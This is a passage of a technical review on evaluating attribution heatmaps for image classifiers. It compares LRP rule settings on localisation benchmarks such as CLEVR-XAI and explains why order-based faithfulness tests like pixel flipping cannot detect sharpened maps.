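The composite with α = 2, β = 1 had the highest share on three of the four networks and the lowest top-k intersection on all four. Its maps were also the most concentrated. On VGG-16, for example, their sparseness was 0.84, against 0.62 for the composite with z-plus. The higher share therefore probably comes at least partly from contrast. Contrast may not explain all of it, because a map's few strongest pixels can be well placed even when its many weak ones are badly ordered. If the order of the pixels matters most, the composite with z-plus is the better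 choice on all four networks.

A map can get a good localisation score without being specific to the class. On VGG-16, using the z-plus rule throughout the network produced practically the same map for the correct class as for a random other class, yet its scores were almost as good as those of the composite with z-plus. When a picture has one large object, a map of anything that activates the network will mostly fall on that object.

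The scores were much lower on busier pictures. Pahde and colleagues also tested the three settings on VOC 2012 and MS COCO, two sets of everyday scenes, using exact masks instead of boxes. With VGG-16, the highest share was 0.44 on VOC and 0.39 on COCO, both for the composite with α = 2, β = 1. Even with that composite, more than half of the relevance was outside the object. The composite with z-plus again had the better top-k intersection, at 0.47 against 0.41 on VOC.

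Merging batch normalisation is a useful check on what these scores measure. It leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so any change in the score must come from the explanation. On DenseNet-121, merging raised the share for the z-plus rule from 0.53 to 0.73, and top-k intersection from 0.58 to 0.72. On EfficientNet-B0, it lowered the share for the composite with α = 2, β = 1 from 0.79 to 0.73. Two published maps for the same function can therefore differ by 20 points because only one was computed after merging.

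Pahde and colleagues also searched for good γ values in the gamma rule. They divided a VGG-13 network into four groups of layers and tried six values from 0 to 10 in each, with and without merging, for a total of 2,592 combinations. The best combination for localisation differed from the best ones for faithfulness and sparseness, but all three measures were better with a high γ in the lowest convolutional layers, where ignoring most negative contributions made the maps less noisy. The γ in the fully connected layers mostly determined how much a map depended on the chosen class. This fits Kohlbrenner and colleagues' observation that alpha-beta rules near the output make maps less specific.

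### A benchmark where the background is empty

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows how much of the background a network uses. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried to avoid this problem with computer-generated scenes. Each of their 10,000 pictures shows 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface, and the network has to answer a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The relevant object depends on the question, so a heatmap that marks everything in the picture doesn't score highly.

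The network was a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image regions, taking the question into account. It correctly answered 98.2% of the simple questions, each of which is about a single object. The object covers less than 3% of the picture on average, so a map that spread relevance evenly would place a very small share of it on the object.

Among the LRP settings, α = 1, β = 0 in all hidden layers worked best, combined with the box rule in the first layer, which takes into account the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. Arras and colleagues scored the maps once with a mask of the target and once with a mask of all objects. Subtracting one share from the other shows where the misplaced relevance went:

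| Method | Target object | Other objects | Background | Top-k intersection for the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-plus with box rule | 85% | 11% | 4% | 0.72 |
| Z-plus throughout | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 26% | 3% | 0.53 |

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, left the least relevance on the background but put a quarter of the relevance on the wrong objects. It would rank first if we scored these maps only on how clean the background was.

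The best setting here differs from the composites that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend. Using the epsilon rule in the last three layers made the maps slightly worse or no better, and using it in all fully connected layers made them consistently worse. This is probably because the question already changes the activations deep inside a Relation Network, so the z-plus rule can pick out the right object without relying on the layers near the output. Maps made with the epsilon rule in every layer were very poor.

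Arras and colleagues tested their masks using only questions about colour, because an object's colour can be seen only on the object itself. The share for the best LRP setting barely changed, rising from 0.85 to 0.87. The masks still aren't perfect, since they leave out shadows, for instance, which could help the network recognise a shape.

They are also the wrong standard when the network makes a mistake. In one scene, the network labeled a yellow rubber ball brown. According to Arras and colleagues, it had obviously focused on a small brown cylinder. Every method scored 0.0 on that question, including those that correctly marked the cylinder. The benchmark therefore uses only questions the network answered correctly.

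### Squaring in a real benchmark

The share of 0.85 depends partly on how the colour channels are combined. LRP gives each pixel three scores, one for each channel, and the benchmark needs a single number. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways to combine them and chose the one with the best result for each method and measure. Sums of squares worked best for the share, while the largest absolute value of the three, without squaring, worked best for top-k intersection.

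The results of Pahde and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They repeated the test with a Relation Network and LRP settings like those of Arras and colleagues. These are their results for simple questions after merging batch normalisation:

| How the colour channels were combined | Share | Top-k intersection | Sparseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest absolute value | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
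| Sum of squared positive values | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The share nearly doubled, and background relevance, which here includes the other objects, fell from 54% to 17%. But the fraction of top pixels on the target hardly changed. This looks very much like the worked example, although the two calculations differ in how they treat negative scores as well as in squaring.

CLEVR-XAI used the best way of combining channels for each method, so its comparison between methods is still reasonably fair, and LRP also ranks first by top-k intersection. However, the 0.85 is not comparable with a share calculated from unsquared scores.

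### Ground truth that a person designed

Even with artificial images, someone has to decide what a mask includes. Tjoa and Guan tried the clamp filter on cell pictures that a program draws together with their masks, so there are no labelling errors. One level of ground truth marks the whole cell, and a second marks the features that distinguish its class, such as a bar across a round cell, the coloured border of a rectangular one, or the number of tails. Two levels are more informative than a single outline because a heatmap can highlight the cell but miss the feature that identifies its class.

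Tjoa and Guan sorted the pixels of each map into bands and counted a pixel as correct only if its band matched the mask. Recall was generally low for all eight methods, none of which used an alpha-beta rule. The three networks were between 95% and 99% accurate, but most maps had gaps and left the inside of the cell unmarked. A map that leaves the interior blank may be accurate if the network recognises the class by the cell's border, but Tjoa and Guan count this as a failure of the map.

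One of the ten classes has no cell, so its mask is empty, even though the network must recognise that class from the background alone. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that their masks depend on human judgement and that there may be no single correct way to draw them.

### When a mask can tell us about the model

A heatmap's match with a mask is evidence about the model only if nothing outside the mask could have affected the output. We can't assume this for an ordinary photograph, so a high score shows only that the heatmap matches the region a person marked.

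CLEVR-XAI comes closer, because its grey surface contains no information about the answer. But a network can respond to something uninformative, so it is still an assumption that this network learned to ignore the surface. Its high accuracy and the colour test support that assumption.

Mosaics of photographs, like the ones Vukadin and colleagues used to test absLRP, have the same weakness. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows a mosaic with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The dogs share simple features, so each can raise the score of the other's breed, and a map that marks both may be correct.

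In the DiFull test by Rao and colleagues, the network processes each picture in a mosaic separately and gives each its own output, which the other pictures can't influence. Any relevance that a method assigns to the other pictures when explaining that output is therefore wrong. Rao and colleagues put pictures of the same class in two corners to catch methods that mark whatever looks like the class. Grad-CAM, a widely used class activation mapping method, marked a butterfly that couldn't have affected the output.

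DiFull can't help us choose between alpha-beta settings, though. The basic, gamma and alpha-beta rules all give zero relevance to an input whose connections have zero weight, because it contributes nothing. They therefore pass the test automatically, however much they overstate or suppress relevance within the connected picture. Rao and colleagues report that LRP can localise better than all the other methods they tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and that results depend on the network's architecture.

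The same caution applies when people use localisation scores to compare models instead of maps. *CBM-Bench* (2026) tested six image classifiers that first predict human-named concepts, such as parts of a bird, and then use them to predict the class. It ranked the models by how much relevance fell inside the mask of the right part, once for each of three attribution methods. If the score mainly reflected the models, the three rankings should have been similar, but their correlations varied from 0.94 to −0.37, depending on the dataset and the pair of methods. These figures are imprecise with only six models, but a negative correlation means that models ranked high with one method tended to rank low with the other.

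## Which faithfulness tests can detect that a map has been sharpened?

Squaring a map can raise the object's share of relevance from 24% to 72% without adding any information about the network. Most common faithfulness tests can't detect this sharpening. Although they compare the map with what the model does when its input changes, they use only the pixels' relevance ranking, so a sharpened map gets the same score as the original.

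### Removing pixels in order

Pixel flipping replaces pixels with a placeholder value one by one, from most to least relevant. After each replacement, the tester runs the network again and records the score of the class being explained. If the map has found the pixels that the network depends on, the score falls quickly. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) summarises the result as the area under the curve of these scores, where smaller is better.

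Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to colour photographs by replacing regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. Their summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, then for one image

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

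They averaged this over 5,040 images per dataset, and a higher value is better. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, because they cared mainly about the order of the most relevant regions.

The test can also remove the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good map keeps the class score high for as long as possible. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that the two directions test opposite ends of the map's ranking. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the most relevant pixels first. If it runs to the end and uses the same filling for missing pixels as least-relevant-first removal, it produces the same pictures in reverse order.

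### Why a finished map keeps its score

All these tests use the map only to rank the pixels. A strictly increasing transform keeps the larger of any two scores larger, so the ranking stays the same. The network then receives the same altered images in the same order, so the test score can't change. The fractional amplifier is strictly increasing, and so is a power transform that keeps the signs.

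In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) demonstrated this with a heatmap of a bird photograph. They multiplied the map by different coefficients and applied a softmax, which exponentiates the values and rescales them to sum to 1. The four resulting maps ranged from diffuse to tightly focused, but all had the same deletion and insertion scores. Some tests deliberately discard the sizes of the values. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, for example, reduces each map to two groups, the top K% of pixels and the rest, before scoring it.

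There are three exceptions to this invariance:

- Clipping creates ties, so the score depends on how the software breaks them. A percentile threshold creates its ties at the bottom of the ranking. Removing the least relevant pixels first runs into them immediately, while a most-relevant-first test that stops at 15% may never reach them.
- Absolute values reorder a signed map. A pixel at −0.8 ranks below one at +0.5, but above it once the signs are gone. Squaring without restoring the signs has the same effect.
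- Pooling pixels into patches after the transform can change the order of the patches. Suppose one patch has a single pixel at 0.9 and three at 0, and another has four pixels at 0.3. The patches sum to 0.9 and 1.2. An amplifier that doubles everything above half the maximum changes the sums to 1.8 and 1.2, so the first patch now ranks higher. If the tester pools first and amplifies afterwards, the order stays the same.

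A test can also use both pooling and absolute values. Gevaert and colleagues describe a segment's score as the average attribution of its pixels, but their formula averages the absolute values.

### Tests that use the size of the scores

A test can detect a transform that preserves the order of the relevance scores only if it compares their sizes. One such test, called occlusion or leave-one-out, removes pixels or patches one at a time, leaving the rest in place, and records how far the class score falls each time. The tester then calculates the linear correlation between these falls and the relevance scores, since a rank correlation would ignore their sizes.

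Sensitivity-n extends this to random sets of $n$ pixels by correlating the total relevance of each set with the effect of removing it. Gevaert and colleagues used 100 sets per image, a tiny sample of the possible sets in a large photograph, so they also tried removing whole segments and found that version less noisy.

Gomez and colleagues instead correlate the change in the class score at each step of deletion or insertion with the relevance of the area just removed or restored. For six kinds of map of a ResNet-50 trained on birds, the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.57 for deletion and from −0.12 to −0.04 for insertion. Because the original maps already score about zero on the insertion test, it is unlikely to detect that sharpening made them worse.

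Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses the map to predict how much the output will change, and measures the squared error. The definition covers any change to the input. If the change is to remove a random set $S$ of pixels, and the map contains relevance scores, it becomes

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\left(\beta\sum_{i \in S} R_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\big)\right)^2\right]$$

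Here $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without those pixels, and a lower error is better. β is 1 in the original definition, but Yeh and colleagues first rescale each map in their experiments by the β that minimizes the error, so that they can compare methods with different units.

The best map depends on which changes the tester chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the only change is to remove the whole image, any map with the right total is optimal, however the relevance is distributed. If the changes remove one pixel at a time, the occlusion map is optimal, and for infinitesimal changes the gradient is. *FRInGe* (2026) calculates infidelity using random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02, which is much closer to testing the gradient than to testing what happens when an object disappears.

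Yeh and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps with low infidelity help people. They trained one network to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it. Sixteen people then used heatmaps to guess which half a network relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the map optimised for infidelity and 47% to 53% of the time with three others. But the researchers had optimised that map for removing exactly the two halves people had to choose between, so the test favoured it.

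### Four pixels under each test

Suppose a network's output is 2.0, and removing any of four pixels lowers it by 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, regardless of which others are missing. The original map gives each pixel a relevance equal to its effect. Removing the pixels from most to least relevant takes the output from 2.0 to 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the AOPC is (0 + 1.0 + 1.6 + 1.9 + 2.0)/5 = 1.3. Random orders would give an average AOPC of 1.0. The correlation and infidelity below use the effect of removing each pixel on its own.

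| Map | Scores | AOPC | Correlation | Infidelity, β = 1 | Infidelity, best β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All values doubled | 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.365 | 0 |
| Amplifier | 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.99 | 0.340 | 0.006 |
| Squared | 1.0, 0.36, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.97 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

The AOPC is the same in every row. A clamp filter at half the maximum would tie the first two pixels and give 1.30 or 1.22, depending on which is flipped first. A pass filter, which deletes the two strong scores, would give at most 0.82, so pixel flipping easily detects this filter.

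Without rescaling, infidelity mostly measures the scale of the map's values. It gives the worst score to the map with all values doubled, even though that map would look identical to the original when plotted. Rescaling by the best β leaves only the changes in proportion, and squaring distorts this map more than the amplifier does.

Linear correlation ignores constant shifts as well as scale, so it can fail to detect sharpening. The earlier map has 4 object pixels at 0.8 and 100 background pixels at 0.1, which we again assume are the true effects. Any sharpening that keeps these two levels distinct only stretches and shifts the map, so the correlation stays at exactly 1, even after squaring. Infidelity does detect the change. After the best rescaling for single-pixel removals, the squared map's error is 21% of a blank map's, and the amplified map's is 6%.

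Removing larger areas makes the problem more obvious. Removing the whole background would lower the output by 10, but the squared map, with the same β, predicts a fall of only 1.3. Yeh and colleagues recommend removing square patches for a related reason. Removing a few scattered pixels takes away little information while their neighbours are still there.

A map's score on a magnitude test can also improve after sharpening. If the true effects were 1.0, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, squaring the values in the original map would correct it. Sharpening a finished map can therefore make it more faithful, but only a test that uses the sizes of the values can show whether it did.

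### Matching the test to the transform

An amplifier inside the backward pass can change which pixels rank highest, so pixel flipping can test it. In the earlier example with three hidden neurons, amplifying the hidden layer moved pixel 1 ahead of pixel 2. If the original scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3 were the true effects of removing the pixels, the AOPC would fall from 1.025 to 1.0. Pixel flipping can also test the alpha-beta rules, Rectified Gradient and a low temperature, since they too can change the ranking. But pixel flipping cannot detect a change inside the network that leaves the final order intact. Detecting an amplifier applied to the finished map always requires a magnitude test.

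*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight faithfulness criteria. Only infidelity and a correlation like Sensitivity-n use the attribution values directly. The other six, including AOPC, insertion and two tests from language processing, use only the set of features that the explanation selects or ranks highest. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is supposed to claim. Sharpening does no harm if the map is presented purely as a ranking, but the attribution values need testing if readers assume that a pixel twice as bright mattered twice as much. Most people probably read heatmaps that way, at least roughly.

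A map can pass a magnitude test and still rank features badly. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a model's score is 20, and removing its four features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. A map with those values has zero infidelity for single removals. Yet removing its top two features lowers the score by 14, while removing the other two lowers it by 19. Either of the last two features can substitute for the other, so each looks unimportant until both are removed. An amplifier would make them look even less important, and a single-pixel test would barely penalize the change.

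### ARCC, a score that reacts to brightness

Domeniconi and colleagues designed ARCC, the score they used for RefineCAM, partly to detect changes that pixel flipping misses. It is the harmonic mean of three terms:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

ROAD is the gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, averaged over removals of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, computed after multiplying the image by the first. Complexity is in effect the map's average brightness. In the earlier example, where raising a map to the power 1/8 left ROAD unchanged, ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

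That transform flattened the map, whereas sharpening a map lowers its complexity and so raises ARCC. For example, with a coherency of 0.9 and a ROAD score of 0.71, reducing complexity from 0.3 to 0.1 raises ARCC from 0.76 to 0.83. Coherency might fall and offset this, but the formula doesn't require it to. ARCC can therefore detect sharpening and score it as an improvement.

To validate the score, Domeniconi and colleagues drew circles, squares and triangles over backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* The backgrounds carried no information about the shape, and four networks classified the images with about 99% accuracy. They made maps for these networks with ten attribution methods, then checked how well each metric agreed with the cosine similarity between the map and the shape's mask. ARCC agreed best. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, it did about as well as ROAD.

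The two results may differ because the metrics differ. Cosine similarity with a mask also rewards sharpening. In the example with 4 object pixels and 100 background pixels, squaring raises the similarity from 0.85 to almost 1. ARCC loses its advantage on the FunnyBirds score, which depends on what happens when parts of the bird are missing. So there is only weak evidence that ARCC's extra terms measure faithfulness and not just compactness.

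The idea that a good map is compact is older than ARCC. Samek and colleagues used the file size of the compressed heatmap as an auxiliary sign of quality. *FRInGe* reports sparseness only as a description and excludes it from its faithfulness results, which is safer when the maps may have been sharpened.

Tests that use the map as a mask, such as coherency, have another problem because a sharper map lets through less of the picture. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of language models, where methods with different score distributions can lose different amounts of information. The paper adjusts for the expected loss before comparing the methods.

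### Pictures with holes in them

The main objection to removal tests, as with the erased watermark earlier, is that the altered images are unlike the training data. The output may fall because an image is strange, not because important evidence is missing. Gomez and colleagues compared a network's internal representations of altered and ordinary bird photographs. Masking 40% of the picture was already enough to move the representations far from those of ordinary photographs, while blurring seemed to move them less.

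This can bias comparisons between sharp and smooth maps. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that isolated holes lower the output beyond the effect of the information they remove. A rule that scatters its highest scores could then beat one that groups them, even if the pixels it ranks highest matter less. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that the output fell fastest at first with Integrated Gradients, but the decline then stalled. It connects this with adversarial examples, which are small changes that fool a network without removing much evidence.

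One reply is to delete the top-ranked pixels from the training images too and retrain, so that the new network has been trained on images with holes. ROAR (Remove and Retrain) does this, and Kim and colleagues' test of Rectified Gradient was similar. Gevaert and colleagues object that the new network can learn to use other pixels, or even the shape of the holes, so the test identifies which pixels are informative in the data rather than which ones the original network used. Arras and colleagues warn that retraining introduces a mismatch with the model the heatmap was supposed to explain.

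Inpainting keeps the original network and fills each hole with plausible content, as ROAD does by blending in the surroundings. But this changes what the test measures. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a feature with a reference value and averaging over the values it could take, given the rest of the input. The two agree in general only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. If inpainting can reconstruct a boat's mast from the pixels around it, removing the mast will hardly affect the output, even if the network relied on it.

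It takes less work to repeat the test with several fillings and check whether the methods keep the same ranking. Gevaert and colleagues consider three fillings. The average colour barely changes pixels that were already close to it, random colours add unnatural fine detail, and blurring may leave the information in place. In their deletion test, they remove at most 15% of the pixels so that the images stay closer to real photographs.

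Running the test in both directions also helps, as *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) does for each kind of filling. If accuracy drops sharply when the supposedly least important pixels are replaced first, either the map is wrong or the filling itself is causing the drop. Arras and colleagues suggest two reference points, a random order and the best order that a brute-force search can find.

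None of these remedies helps pixel flipping detect an order-preserving change to a finished map. They change what replaces the removed pixels or which network processes the altered image, but pixel flipping still removes the same pixels in the same order for the original and sharpened maps.

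## What happens to faithfulness as amplification increases?

Amplification can raise or lower faithfulness, depending on which contributions it favours. Weighting positive contributions more than negative ones often improves pixel-flipping scores, at least up to a point. Weighting the largest contributions more than smaller ones can greatly improve localisation while making pixel-flipping scores worse. Most of the evidence comes from changes to the backward pass, since amplifying a finished map doesn't change its pixel-flipping score.

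### Varying beta and gamma

For the 2026 version of their work on averaged LRP maps, Binder and colleagues ran pixel flipping on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and Swin-V2-Tiny. The maps were less faithful when β was too high or γ was too low. The plots compare suitable values with extreme ones, so they show the direction of the effect but not the best setting.

Both results favour giving more weight to positive contributions, since a higher β or a lower γ gives more weight to negative ones. Neither experiment could go further in this direction than the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions.

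For Swin-V2-Tiny, the supplement gives 10 as an example of a γ that is too low and 1,000 as an appropriate one. At γ = 10, an active ReLU neuron without a bias passes down at most 1.2 times its relevance. But many neurons in a transformer have no ReLU, so they can receive relevance even when their sums are strongly negative. For these neurons, the gamma rule can itself create a near-cancellation. Binder and colleagues warn in their 2025 preprint that the denominator can come close to zero if γ is too small.

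Take a neuron with contributions of +1 and −10.9, which sum to −9.9:

| Rule | Adjusted sum | Shares, as multiples of the neuron's relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | −9.9 | −0.10 and 1.10 |
| Gamma, γ = 10 | 0.1 | 110 and −109 |
| Gamma, γ = 1,000 | 990.1 | 1.01 and −0.01 |

At γ = 10, the rule multiplies the positive contribution by 11, which almost exactly balances the negative one, so the neuron sends very large shares of relevance into the map. At γ = 1,000, the shares are small again, but nearly all the relevance wrongly goes to the input with the positive contribution, even though the −10.9 from the other input made the sum negative. Some implementations avoid both problems by favouring the contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's sum.

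The stability measurements in the supplement fit this explanation. On EfficientNet-V2-S with γ = 100, gamma maps averaged over 25 noisy copies of a photograph varied about five times as much as squared-gradient maps, even after rescaling. Lifted-γ, a version of the rule that tunes γ automatically, removed this disadvantage. However, the preprint's result was the reverse for the same network and γ, with gradient maps varying 3.2 times as much as gamma maps. The set-up clearly matters, so a γ value that works in one implementation may fail in another.

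### Occlusion results

An earlier experiment also suggests that ignoring negative signals can help. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared several LRP variants with three gradient-based methods and with Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative gradients at every ReLU. They tested the methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

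For each map, the researchers found the 30 square regions with the highest average score and replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the image. The squares were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so the larger ones covered at most about 13% of a standard 224 by 224 pixel image. The paper describes this as measuring a correlation, but it plots the class probabilities that remain after the replacements. Replacing the regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants lowered the probability substantially more than replacing those chosen by the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, or Integrated Gradients.

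Part of this advantage may come from averaging the scores within each square. In a map speckled with positive and negative scores, the scores inside a square largely cancel, so the squares are ranked poorly even if many individual pixels are correct. A map with mostly positive scores doesn't have this problem. The experiment therefore supports favouring positive signals when the reader cares about regions, but it is weaker evidence about single pixels.

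### Why a moderate amount can be best

A small example shows how faithfulness can first rise and then fall as γ increases. Suppose an image has five patches, A to E, and the network has three ReLU neurons whose activations add up to the output:

| Neuron | Contributions | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A +4, B +3 | 7 |
| 2 | C +6, A −4 | 2 |
| 3 | D +5, E −4.9 | 0.1 |

The output is 9.1. The next table gives each patch's relevance under four settings. The last row is the average output over five removals, made in order from the most to the least relevant patch, so lower is better.

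| Patch | Fall in output if removed alone | Basic (γ = 0) | γ = 0.25 | γ = 2 | Z-plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 3.43 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 4.29 | 2.57 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| E | −4.9 | −4.9 | −0.36 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Pixel-flipping score | | 3.62 | 2.26 | 3.06 | 3.06 |

The basic rule ranks D second, although removing D lowers the output by only 0.1. D's large score comes from a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel. At γ = 0.25, that score is less than a tenth of its original size, and the ranking is close to the best possible one, which would score 2.06.

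A larger γ creates a different error. Patch A excites neuron 1 and inhibits neuron 2 by the same amount, so removing it alone doesn't change the output. The basic rule correctly gives A zero relevance because its two shares cancel. Increasing γ shrinks A's negative share but leaves its positive share unchanged, so the map loses the inhibition that the network used. A overtakes B once γ passes 1 and is the top patch by γ = 2.

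The two effects work at different rates. This table shows the total relevance a neuron passes down, ignoring signs, and the ratio of negative to positive relevance. P is again the sum of the positive contributions, and N is the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones.

| γ | Total passed down, N = 0.98P | Total passed down, N = 0.5P | Negative per unit of positive, N = 0.5P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
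| 0 | 99 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0005 |

A γ of 0.05 removes 70% of the relevance from the neuron with near-cancellation and barely changes the relevance of the ordinary one. By γ = 2, near-cancellation is no longer a problem, so increasing γ further mainly removes negative evidence from neurons that never had it. The best value depends on how many neurons of each kind a network has, and the example was built to show both effects.

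Lowering the temperature concentrates each neuron's relevance on its largest contributions, which causes another loss. As the temperature approaches zero in this example, A receives all 7 units from neuron 1 and B receives none, although removing B lowers the output most. B's contribution is positive, but A's is slightly larger, so this loss does not depend on negative contributions.

### Sharper routing on a vision transformer

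*Playing the Network Backward*, which describes the alpha-beta rule as a routing game, measures the trade-off most directly in its case study. The study mainly uses ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and photographs from 50 ImageNet classes with exact object masks. The researchers searched 2,021 configurations across all methods on 50 validation images, chose the settings with the best localisation for each method, and tested them once on 565 other images.

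AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers. The table includes maximum sensitivity, which measures how much the map can change when the image changes slightly. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Method | Share inside mask | Top-k intersection | Pixel flipping, first 5% | Pixel flipping, first 20% | Maximum sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 0.509 | 0.699 | 8.19 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
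| Routing tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 0.788 | 8.27 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.809 | 7.77 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 2 | 0.644 | 0.816 | 7.93 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 0.386 | 8.45 | 8.08 | 1.290 |

Tuning the routing game for localisation raised the share of relevance inside the mask by 20 points, to the highest value of any method. Top-k intersection also rose, so the gain didn't come only from contrast. But pixel flipping got worse by 0.51 over the first 20% of pixels, which is nearly a third of the 1.65 gap between the plain gradient and AttnLRP on that measure.

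The loss in faithfulness comes mostly from pixels of middling rank. Over the first 5% of pixels, the exact and tuned maps differ by only 0.08, and their confidence intervals overlap. If both scores are averages over the pixels removed, as the values suggest, the difference over the next 15% is about 0.65. The tuned map therefore finds the strongest evidence about as well as the exact map, but is worse at ranking what comes after it. We would expect this if sharper routing leaves moderately strong inputs with too little relevance.

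The rise in maximum sensitivity has a similar cause. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 6 and 5, and a little noise swaps them. At the standard temperature of 1, the first input's share falls from 0.55 to 0.45. At 0.4, the temperature in the tuned version, it falls from 0.61 to 0.39. The same swap therefore changes the shares more than twice as much, and this happens at every layer. A steady map is not necessarily faithful, though. The exact alpha-beta rule was steadier than AttnLRP and the gamma rule but did worse than both on pixel flipping.

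### How much of this is due to temperature?

The tuned version has a different temperature from the exact rule, but it also has a smaller stabiliser (0.1 instead of 0.5) and reduces the attention given to tokens whose attention scores would vary most if the input were noisy. We therefore can't isolate the effect of temperature from the comparison in the table.

A separate sweep varied only the temperature around the tuned setting. The share inside the mask fell steadily from 0.723 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.461 at 1, which is below the exact rule's 0.509. Temperature can therefore account for the whole gain in localisation, and the other changes seem to have been slightly harmful at a temperature of 1.

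Faithfulness neither rose nor fell steadily as amplification increased in this sweep, so not every step towards a sharper map reduced faithfulness. A user therefore can't rely on a localisation score to find the amplification level at which the map best describes the network.

The researchers also chose a second configuration of the routing game by its faithfulness scores. It reached 6.78 on pixel flipping over the first 20%, slightly better than the exact rule's 6.97 but still behind AttnLRP. So adjusting the routing isn't inherently harmful. Faithfulness fell in the main comparison because the researchers chose those settings by how well the map matched a human mask.

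Another version of the game averages the maps of 50 transformed copies of the image, which suppresses the grid pattern left by the transformer's patches. At a temperature of 1, averaging barely raised the share inside the mask, from 0.509 to 0.520, but worsened pixel flipping from 6.97 to 7.72, a larger loss than tuning for localisation caused. Tuning the averaged version as well raised the share to 0.698 and worsened pixel flipping by only another 0.08. Smoothing can therefore also make a map less faithful, and sharpening the map afterwards may reduce its faithfulness only slightly further.

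### Other networks and photographs

The same split between localisation and faithfulness appeared on two convolutional networks. The localisation-tuned routing game had the largest share inside the mask on both:

| Network | Tuned routing game | Best other method | Best on pixel flipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.685 | 0.613 (epsilon rule) | Epsilon rule |
| ResNet-50 | 0.719 | 0.711 (gamma rule) | Gamma rule |

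On ResNet-50, the gain in localisation is statistically significant but tiny, so it does little to offset the loss of faithfulness. Class activation maps and methods that mask parts of the image also did better than the game on top-k intersection and the pointing game for both networks.

On VGG-16, the epsilon rule was the most faithful method even though it gives no preference to positive contributions, which is evidence against the view that favouring them always helps. In Gibaru and Nyiri's test on the same type of network, the z-plus rule did better than the basic rule, but they pooled the scores over patches. The epsilon rule damps near-cancellation, which may be enough for VGG-16 when the test works on pixels.

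To check that the settings weren't specific to one set of photographs, the researchers reused them unchanged on 2,743 image-class pairs from Pascal VOC 2012, but retuned the competing methods. The routing game still had the largest share of relevance inside the object mask, at 0.459 against 0.413 for the best competitor, an earlier attribution method for transformers. However, more than half of its relevance was still outside the object, and LRP rules again led on faithfulness.

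### Where favouring positive contributions helped

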